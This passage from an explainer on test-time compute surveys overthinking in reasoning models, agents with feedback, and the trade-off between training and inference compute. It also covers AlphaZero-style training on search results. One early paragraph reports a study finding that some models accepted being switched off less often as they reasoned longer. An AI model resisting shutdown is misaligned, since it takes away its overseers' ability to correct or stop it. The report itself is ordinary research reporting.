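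The reasoning texts suggest two causes. Models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, so longer reasoning gave them more opportunities to work irrelevant details into the answer. They also recognised the wording of famous puzzles and applied the complicated standard solutions to trivial questions. When the researchers worded a counting question to resemble a well-known paradox, adding more distractions raised accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

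Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including a few examples of real students in the prompt largely fixed the problem. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, higher budgets had mixed effects, but a model's longest answers were its least accurate. In those answers, it often tested one hypothesis after another and reconsidered deductions it had already made.

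Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% with the least reasoning to 47% with the most, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend.

The researchers designed the main tasks to provoke failures and found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The experiments therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not that it often does.

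Later tests on other models still find the effect in some settings. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the gpt-oss and Qwen3 families and found that some models benefit from long reasoning on hard problems, while others do better with short reasoning at every level of difficulty. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested when the prompt contained misleading material. Without that material, longer answers were better on two benchmarks and worse on two. That experiment also ranked a model's own answers by length, so it doesn't establish that the extra length caused the errors. No one seems to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on the frontier models of 2026.

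### Agents that get feedback

An agent runs a program or a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents' scores often continue to rise at budgets far beyond those in the experiments above. The UK's AI Security Institute found that success rates on its set of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the token budget. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the gain was about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

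In longer cyber exercises, the scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. But on the hardest tasks in the narrow set, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so more compute could hardly raise those scores, though it might help on harder tasks.

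These results are consistent with agents eventually reaching a plateau. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. A test with too small a token budget can end before reaching that point.

Outside feedback can delay the plateau because it gives the model information that wasn't in the prompt or the weights. A web page can supply the missing birthday, and a failed test can reveal a wrong assumption about how a program works. In the simple model above, an error message raises a by helping the model find its mistake, and a passed test lowers b by giving the model a reason to leave a correct answer alone. With a at 2%, a good test that reduces b from 5% to 0.1% would raise the accuracy at which the model settles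 from 29% to 95%. However, agents and models without tools usually work on different tasks, so comparing their curves can't isolate the effect of feedback.

Balachandran and colleagues tested feedback more directly. After each wrong answer, a second copy of the model, which was given the correct answer, commented on the mistake without revealing the solution. This helped o1 more than a similar budget of independent attempts with a perfect checker. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained for long reasoning, did better with independent attempts on AIME problems, perhaps because its comments on the mathematics were less useful. More attempts raised GPT-4o's success on easy route problems from 42% to 95%, but barely helped on hard ones. A critic with the answer isn't available for new problems, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

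Even with good feedback, several independent runs can be a better use of the budget than one long run. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with machine-checked proofs of their correctness. Performance showed no sign of levelling off over several orders of magnitude of compute. But when a single agent revised its own work, starting a second independent run became better than continuing the first after only 22 model calls. When several agents divided a problem into smaller goals and shared their progress, it was worth continuing a single run for about 1,200 calls. Dividing the work probably helps because an agent can check and keep one part while it works on another.

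On open mathematical problems, an exact checker may help little when the model lacks the right idea. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems, which Bloom had chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI allows each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, so a full run can cost up to $20,400. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the problems had been solved, with or without AI, so at least some were within reach.

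A score at one budget can't show whether Astra had reached a plateau or would have solved more with ten times the money. Lean can reject every flawed proof, but a rejection may not indicate which approach would work.

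## How much training compute inference can replace

When a model isn't good enough for a task, its developer can let it search for longer or train a stronger model. If both would reach the same performance, the extra search compute can be compared with the training compute it replaces. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15. For language models, this ratio varies with the task and its difficulty, and at some levels of difficulty one kind of compute can't replace the other.

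### Curves of equal performance

A curve of equal performance joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that give the same score. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and inference compute is on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. If ten times as much inference always replaced a fixed multiple of training, the curve would be a straight diagonal line, and a weak model could match any stronger one by searching long enough.

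Real curves bend because each kind of compute saturates when the other stays fixed. Suppose a system falls short of a perfect score by 1/T + 1/I, where T is training compute and I is inference compute, in arbitrary units. Using 20 units of each gives a shortfall of 0.1. Using T = 11 and I = 110 gives the same shortfall with 45% less training compute but 5.5 times as much inference compute. Moving to T = 10.1 and I = 1,010 cuts training compute by only another 8% and increases inference compute about ninefold. T must stay above 10, because at 10 the 1/T term alone equals 0.1. The same limit applies to I, so the curve is roughly L-shaped, running almost parallel to an axis at either end. Trading one kind of compute for the other is worthwhile only near the corner.

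### Early estimates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute for several methods. For MCTS, they extended Jones's experiments with Hex. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to replace a factor of 10 in training compute, but strong players needed only 13 times as much to replace a factor of 40. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Larger networks could not gain the last 500 Elo without more search, so only one combination of training and search compute minimised both.

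The estimates for repeated sampling use published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs per problem, about 28 times as much inference compute made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. Further inference could not replace more training because the filter that picked the ten programs sometimes discarded correct ones. When the system could check every program, a millionfold increase in inference compute made up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute.

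The evidence for the millionfold figure is weak. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data and had low confidence in the result. On an easier set of mathematics problems, coverage levelled off even though one correct answer among all the samples was enough to count a problem as solved. Their rule of thumb for most language tasks was that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute would save about one order of magnitude of training compute. They expected combinations of methods to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because similar methods interfere with each other. These findings and estimates all predate reasoning models.

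### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025) is the conference version of the paper discussed above. Snell, Lee and colleagues first looked for the best way to use a given amount of inference compute. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by the model's pass rate over 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with more compute, probably because it exploited errors in the process reward model, and best-of-N was safer. On levels 3 and 4, beam search did better than best-of-N. On level 5, neither made meaningful progress.

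They also trained the model to revise its own answers. Easy problems benefited most from a single chain of revisions, and harder ones from a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. The model changed about 38% of its correct answers to incorrect ones when it kept revising, so they used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the answers in a chain.

Using the best method for each difficulty level matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 samples instead of 256. But that figure leaves out the compute needed to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues showed that verifier scores could replace the answer key for this purpose, but they still drew 2,048 samples per problem to get the scores, far more than the 192 saved. The method needs a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute before it saves any in practice.

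For the comparison with a model about 14 times larger, they held total compute equal across training and use. The larger model answered each question once, and the smaller one spent the difference on search. Let X be the smaller model's training compute and Y its inference compute with one attempt per question. A model M times larger costs M(X + Y) in total, so the smaller model can multiply its inference by M + (M − 1)X/Y. With the usual estimates of compute per token, and a verifier that doubles the cost of inference, this is

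$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{2R}$$

where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in pretraining. The fewer questions the model has to answer, the more of the saved training compute each one gets. With M = 14, the smaller model can afford about 258 samples per question when R is 0.08, 63 when R is 0.4, and only 16 when R is 11.

When the smaller model revised its answers and R was 0.08, its accuracy was about 22% higher in relative terms than the larger model's on easy questions, and it was also ahead on hard ones. When R was 11, it was still ahead on easy questions but about 37% behind on hard ones. Search guided by the process reward model did worse, ranging from 19% ahead on easy questions at the lowest R to 53% behind on hard ones at the highest. Very low pass rates would explain the losses. If the smaller model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 258 samples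 have only a 2.5% chance of including a solution.

The comparison somewhat favors search. The larger model got no search, and the formula seems to count verifier compute in its total, though it doesn't need a verifier for a single answer. Without that compute, the smaller model would get about 9 samples at the heaviest load instead of 16. Still, the dependence on difficulty is probably general. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives it in a simplified mathematical model, where extra sampling beats extra training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

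A developer who expects users to sample repeatedly can also train the small model differently. The standard recipe, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, uses about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added repeated sampling to the calculation and found that much smaller models, trained for much longer, did better. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage, while one with 455 million, trained with the same compute, reached 27.3%. The small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and it could make 27 attempts with the inference compute the larger one needed for two.

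All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the comparison measured only coverage. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews many such comparisons and finds recurring gaps: studies count a success before the system has chosen an answer, rely on information that a deployed system won't have, or leave out some costs.

### Estimates for reasoning models

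Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the August 2026 study that found plateaus in every release period. He also used public test results to estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute. He grouped the results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten highest scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models needed about 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, compared with 111,300 for models trained with ten times as much compute.

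Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of 25 for a factor of ten. His token counts give a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed. But he counted tokens, and a token from a larger model takes more compute. If the models followed the Chinchilla recipe, ten times the training compute would mean about three times as many parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Inference could therefore replace training at a considerably better rate than the one he gives.

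Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores levelled off at higher token counts. The gain from each multiplication of the token count showed no consistent trend.

Averaging the top ten scores in each group is a poor way to find plateaus, because the average depends on the size of the group. If scores are normally distributed, the top ten of 20 results average about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean, while the top ten of 100 average about 1.7. If few models use very large numbers of tokens, their top-ten average will look low for that reason alone, and a rising curve can appear to flatten. The models in neighbouring groups also differ in age and training method, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one model used more tokens. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

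His comparison of two open OpenAI models avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. Larger models generally benefited more from extra tokens on harder tests. These gains are estimated from only two effort settings per model, but the pattern agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding that search is least able to replace training on the problems a weak model finds hardest.

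### Cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

People who buy access to models care more about cost in dollars than about orders of magnitude of compute. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-priced models, each given up to four times the token allowance of a single attempt, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. Its benchmark, SELF-POT, includes the cost of every model call, including calls that select or criticise answers. The table shows accuracy and average cost per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five.

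| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 95% at $0.103 | 77% at $0.051 | 87% at $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93% at $0.028 | 99% at $0.013 | 99% at $0.027 |
| Workflows across apps (160) | 93% at $0.097 | 49% at $0.020 | 51% at $0.020 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 43% at $1.930 | 10% at $0.307 | 10% at $0.363 |

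In mathematics, extra inference gave Flash six more correct answers but made it more expensive than Opus, which was still more accurate. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is half the regular price, Flash cost $0.088 per task and became a reasonable cheaper option. In programming, Flash needed no extra inference. Opus scored 93% there, partly because a software library was missing, and its score rose to 99% when Yang and colleagues supplied the library. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. With a single attempt at each mathematics problem, GLM-5 cost $0.175 per problem, more than Opus, and succeeded 65% of the time.

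How the system chose an answer mattered as much as the number of attempts. When the models wrote three programs and then judged them, they scored an average of 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt, mostly because the judging stage often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the average to 3.6 points above a single attempt. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised it to 6.8 points above and used less compute, because it needed no judge.

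A more accurate selector can be worth using even if it leaves room for fewer attempts. In an invented example from Emadi, each attempt takes one unit of a 12-unit budget and succeeds 20% of the time. A selector that takes 0.1 units per attempt leaves room for ten attempts. It picks a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one, so the system is right 58% of the time. A selector that takes 0.8 units per attempt leaves room for only six, but it picks a correct answer 95% of the time when there is one, which raises the system's accuracy to 70%.

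On the workflows, Flash's successes fell from 78 to 55 when it reviewed its own work after every two steps. Comparing several plans before acting also lowered the five models' average score, but this is weak evidence about the value of planning because the models did not always complete the procedure. MiniMax M2.5, for instance, failed to complete at least one stage on 159 of the 160 tasks.

These results don't contradict the exchange rates above. If it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, four times as much inference would replace only about 2.7 times as much training compute, and the gap between Flash and Opus may be much larger than that. Each result comes from a single run per task, and Flash's gain in mathematics wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

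### When training becomes cheaper

A developer pays for training once and for search on every query. If two systems are equally good, the number of queries at which their total costs are equal is

$$\frac{\text{extra training cost}}{\text{saving per query}}$$

Suppose model A took 10²⁴ operations to train and model B took 10²⁵. B answers a query with 10¹⁵ operations, and A can match it with 25 times as many, in line with the 1.4 orders of magnitude above. B took 9 × 10²⁴ more operations to train but uses 2.4 × 10¹⁶ fewer per query, so the two models' total compute is equal after 375 million queries.

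| Queries | Total for A, with search (10²⁴ operations) | Total for B (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 million | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| 375 million | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 26 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 251 | 20 |

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson considered a hypothetical service with 300 million queries a day. After about 30 hours, the extra compute it used for search would exceed the training compute it had saved. A research group with a million difficult queries would stay far below that break-even point, and search would save it nearly 90% of the compute.

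At the break-even point, a model between A and B would use less total compute than either. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split that minimizes this total. Let T be training compute and I the total inference compute over the model's life. If adding α orders of magnitude of inference compute makes up for removing β orders of magnitude of training compute, a small shift from training to inference at equal performance changes the total in proportion to αI − βT. The total is lowest when this expression is zero, so training should take a share α/(α + β) of the total. With α = 1.4 and β = 1, that share is 58%. For 375 million queries, the best model would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 2.1 × 10²⁴ to run, half the total for A or B.

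Epoch AI concludes that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference unless the exchange rate between them is very far from one to one. This conclusion depends on the rate holding near the chosen allocation, and developers have to guess demand in advance. The break-even calculation also assumes that the smaller model can match the larger one if it uses enough search. On the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' study, no tested amount of search made much difference, so the smaller model is not the better choice for those problems at any number of queries.

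Snell and colleagues say that using search to produce training data falls at the low end of R, where search did best against the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla also found signs that producing such data is getting cheaper. Relative to the Chinchilla recipe, models' parameter counts have been halving about every 15 months, so generating each token takes less compute. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell 73-fold a year at the median, though other ways of averaging gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. His data can't show whether developers train successive models on search results.

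## Training on search results in board games

Board games show most clearly what happens when developers train a model on search results, because researchers have published the whole procedure for several games and tested the trained networks both with and without search.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a training loop that they call expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses moves without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that uses the apprentice's policy to decide which moves to examine. Each round has four steps:

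1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records the share of its simulations that went to each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict these shares.
4. The new apprentice takes over from the old one inside the expert, and the next round begins.

In expert iteration, the teacher gets stronger whenever the student does, whereas ordinary distillation copies a fixed teacher, whose strength usually limits the student's.

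Anthony and his co-authors tested the loop on 9×9 Hex. Their first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search without a network, which ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves. They trained a network on its searches of 400,000 positions. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against this expert, so one network evaluation was about as good as 10,000 simulations.

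Adding the network to the search produced a new expert that won 97% of its games against the old one with the same number of simulations. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but the old expert with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against its original version. The network added about 600 Elo points and the doubling about 40, so the old expert would have needed about 14 doublings to match the new one, even if each had helped as much as the first.

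A network trained to predict the share of search visits each move received was 50 Elo stronger than one trained to predict only the move the search chose, though both predicted that move about equally well. When two moves are almost equally good, the search visits both often, so the network is penalized little for confusing them. Training can then focus on positions where the choice matters.

As training went on, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds. Copying a fixed expert would not normally produce that result.

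### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently and used it on Go with far more computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and used no human games. One network outputs both the policy p and the value v. For every move of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations and stores the position together with the visit shares π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

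$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. The middle term is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares. The last term, scaled by a constant c, discourages large weights.

The network gives each move a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the middle term with respect to a move's score is p − π. If the search gave the queen sacrifice 90% of its visits and the policy gave it a probability of 2%, the derivative is −0.88, so the training step raises the score. Once the policy matches the search, the derivative is zero and this term stops changing the policy.

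The value function learns from the results of games, so it can correct errors that search alone can't. If it overrates an extra rook in a type of position where self-play games keep ending in draws, training moves the estimate towards zero.

AlphaZero, the later version for chess, shogi and Go, uses the same loss with z = 0 for a draw. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won at least 55% of games against it. AlphaZero drops this test and always uses the latest weights. Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move and generated 44 million chess games in nine hours. Most of the hardware was doing search, with 5,000 of Google's first-generation machine-learning chips playing the games and 64 second-generation chips training the networks.

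Repeated rounds of search and training can gradually account for lines much longer than any one search examines. A search from a position one move before checkmate finds the mate almost immediately. The value function is then trained to rate that position as won, and a search that starts a few moves earlier can use this estimate without reaching the mate. Each round can carry the information further back from the end of the game.

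### When search improves the policy

In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), Grill, Altché and colleagues explain why visit shares make a useful training target. Let q be the values that the search has estimated for the moves, A the number of legal moves, N the number of simulations and c the exploration constant. The visit shares approximate the set of probabilities y that maximises

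$$\sum_a q_a y_a - \lambda \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{y_a}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A+N}$$

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old policy and y, which penalises departures from the old policy. The penalty shrinks as the search runs more simulations.

Suppose the policy gives 10% probability to a move worth 0.5 and 90% to the only other move, which is worth 0. With c = 1.5 and fixed values, the exact solution gives the better move 33% after 5 simulations, 65% after 50 and 91% after 800. If the values are right, the exact solution is at least as good on average as the old policy, because keeping the old policy is always an option and incurs no penalty.

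When the value estimates are wrong, training on search results can make the policy worse. In the earlier queen sacrifice example, the network misjudged the move on its first visit, and the second visit came only after about 4,600 simulations. With AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, the sacrifice would get a single visit, and training would push the policy's probability for this winning move from 2% toward about 0.1%. Later rounds may correct this if self-play reaches the position after Black's capture. The value function can then learn that White is winning there, and eventually the first visit to the sacrifice returns a value near +1.

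Visit shares can also be a poor target when the search runs too few simulations. If the exact solution stays fixed during the search, a move's share differs from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + N). With 35 legal moves, the limit is 40 percentage points after 50 simulations and 4 points after 800. In practice the solution changes as the search finds better continuations, and it may take many more visits for the shares to reflect a new discovery.

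Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution with a small version of MuZero. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 5 simulations per step, the exact solution did much better than visit shares, mostly because it gave the policy a better training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two performed similarly. They didn't repeat the test on board games, where searches usually have more moves to consider.

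AlphaZero can also fail to improve its policy if its search doesn't visit every move in the current position, a problem that *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) addresses. Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and only the third wins while the other two draw. A player who samples moves from this policy chooses the win 10% of the time, but a search with two simulations tries only the first two moves and never finds it.

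Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero avoid this problem by sampling different moves at random according to the policy. If the search samples two of the three moves and picks the better one, it finds the win about 27% of the time, so it improves on the policy even when it tries only two moves. Both algorithms matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did significantly better than earlier methods with few simulations.

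### How much of the strength goes into the network

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

The network's play without search had still improved greatly from the random moves it began with. Its final rating was close to that of AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015 and searched using 176 graphics processors in this comparison. With a single evaluation per move, the new network would score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

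Part of the remaining gap comes from the tournament's time limit. In AlphaGo Zero's first training run, a three-day run, each self-play search took about 0.4 seconds. If the 40-day run used similar searches, the network learned to imitate much shorter searches than those used in the tournament.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted these moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's self-play network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Accuracy in predicting the moves of a fixed set of players was therefore a poor measure of playing strength.

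### Search in training and search in play

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show the combined effect of everything search did during training. Search provides targets for the policy and chooses the moves in self-play, which determine the positions the network learns from. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured these effects separately with MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

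MuZero searches using a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model takes an internal summary of the situation and a proposed action, and predicts the next summary and the reward. Another part of the network predicts a policy and a value from each summary. MuZero learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, so the summaries needn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the screen or the board.

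Hamrick and colleagues used eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three arcade or arcade-style games, and three simulated control problems. They scaled the scores so that a network with random weights scored 0% and full MuZero scored 100%.

| Search for training targets | Search to choose moves during training | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
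| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using search to set training targets and using it to choose moves during training each added about 20 points, and doing both added nearly 44. The network trained with both reached 90.3% in the final test without search, so most of the benefit of search was already in its weights. Even the weakest version used one step of look-ahead in training, so the table doesn't show how MuZero would perform without its model.

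Results differed greatly between tasks. Search during the final test helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Training targets from full search mattered more for Go and Sokoban, while better data mattered more for Ms. Pac-Man. Search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. More simulations during training generally produced stronger policies, but too many hurt performance in several tasks.

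The researchers also gave the trained agents more search than in training. On the seven tasks other than Go, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below that of normal MuZero, which used between 10 and 50. Errors in the learned model may have accumulated over long imagined sequences. But even with the real simulator in place of the learned model, scores were only about two points higher than normal MuZero's across tasks, so extra search added little to what most of these networks could already do.

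In some games, full tree search may be unnecessary even during training. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari games with a method that trains a model but does no deep search. Its policy network chooses actions directly, and it runs about as fast as methods without a model. This result does not imply that a chess or Go program could drop search in play without losing strength.

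### Distilling Stockfish into a transformer

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a strong chess program's skill one round of distillation can capture. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing.

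They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, predicted a value for every legal move and played the move with the highest value. The table compares its results with those of other players in the same tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the solution is right. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

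| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value function only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value function only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
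| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the transformer's training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But it was 412 Elo weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled the data, which implies a score of about 9% against that version. In fast online games, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, a grandmaster's level, but only 2299 against other programs on the same site. The researchers suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, though the two groups' ratings may also not be comparable.

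The transformer had some help from Stockfish in these online games. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, its scores didn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones, so it might switch back and forth between them. In those cases, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's move.

Larger networks played closer to the teacher's strength. A transformer with 9 million parameters was rated 2025 Elo, and one with 136 million was rated 2259, a gain of roughly 60 Elo per doubling. The last doubling, to 270 million, added 40, but the ratings are too uncertain to tell whether the gain was shrinking. At those rates, matching the teacher would take another seven to ten doublings. The 270-million-parameter network was already too slow for computer chess tournaments, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation beats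 Stockfish when both use the same amount of inference compute.

### Leela and Stockfish as mixtures of training and search

Leela shows how later training can replace search. Using only its value function, it came within 52 Elo of AlphaZero with 400 simulations and solved slightly more puzzles. Choosing a move this way requires evaluating the position after each legal move, which is a one-ply search with about 30 evaluations. Leela therefore needed far fewer evaluations than AlphaZero did for nearly the same strength, although each of its evaluations may have taken more compute.

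Adding a search of 400 simulations to the policy alone still raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo and Leela's by 566. Leela had the stronger policy and gained less, as one would expect if its policy already contained more of what search finds, but two programs are too few to establish a trend.

Leela's developers have since moved from convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring squares, to transformers. Ruoss and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which transformers from Daniel Monroe and the Leela team outperformed Ruoss's networks at comparable sizes while using less compute. Monroe and his colleagues adapted the transformer design to chess, so networks trained on the same search results can differ in strength depending on how they represent the board.

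Stockfish uses distillation to improve its search. Its evaluation network learned from the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish version, which relied on human chess knowledge. The network has to be fast because the program runs it on a huge number of positions. A slower network might evaluate each position more accurately, but the program would have time to evaluate fewer of them.

When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet it didn't lose a game. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't show which program's approach makes better use of compute.

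### Why the loop slows

According to Anthony and colleagues, how much the apprentice improves in a round depends on how much stronger the expert is and how closely the new apprentice can match it. For example, the apprentice gains 200 Elo if search adds 400 and it learns half of that, but only 20 if search adds 100 and it learns a fifth.

The expert's advantage shrinks as the policy improves, because a fixed search budget changes fewer important decisions. In Jones's Hex experiments, the best networks eventually played perfectly, which no search can improve on. Before that point, a larger search budget can restore some of the advantage, but each position in the training data then takes more compute. If each doubling of the search adds about the same number of Elo points, keeping a constant lead over an improving policy requires exponentially more compute.

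AlphaGo Zero's search was still far stronger than its network after 40 days, so a lack of better moves to imitate can't explain all of the slowdown. The network also has limited capacity. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games and gave each the same search time. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, which adds shortcuts between layers, raised the rating by more than 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value function in one network added about 600 more. Since the training games were the same, the difference came from how well each design could learn from the search results in them and use what it learned.

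Some positions require exact calculation, which a network's general judgement cannot easily replace. One example in Go is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it. The chase can cross the whole board, and a single stone on the far side can decide the outcome. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

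A search can run more simulations on difficult positions, whereas an ordinary network does the same amount of computation on every position. Making the network deeper helps only to a point. When Ruoss et al. varied the depth of a small transformer without changing its number of parameters, it solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. The puzzle results in the tournament table also suggest that calculation remains important, because adding 400 simulations to Leela's policy reduced its failures from 11.4% to 0.4%.

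Self-play also leaves many positions unvisited. If both players avoid a move, the network gets little evidence about what happens after it, and the value function can be badly wrong there without affecting the usual games. Hamrick and colleagues exposed such errors by replacing MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of its probability under the policy. In Sokoban, the agent played much worse than its policy alone when it searched just enough to evaluate each of the five possible moves once. This happened even when the real simulator replaced the learned model, so the errors came from the value function.

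To counter this problem, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search and samples its self-play moves in proportion to their visit counts. Both measures make it try moves it would otherwise neglect, but they can't cover every position that an opponent or a new task might produce.

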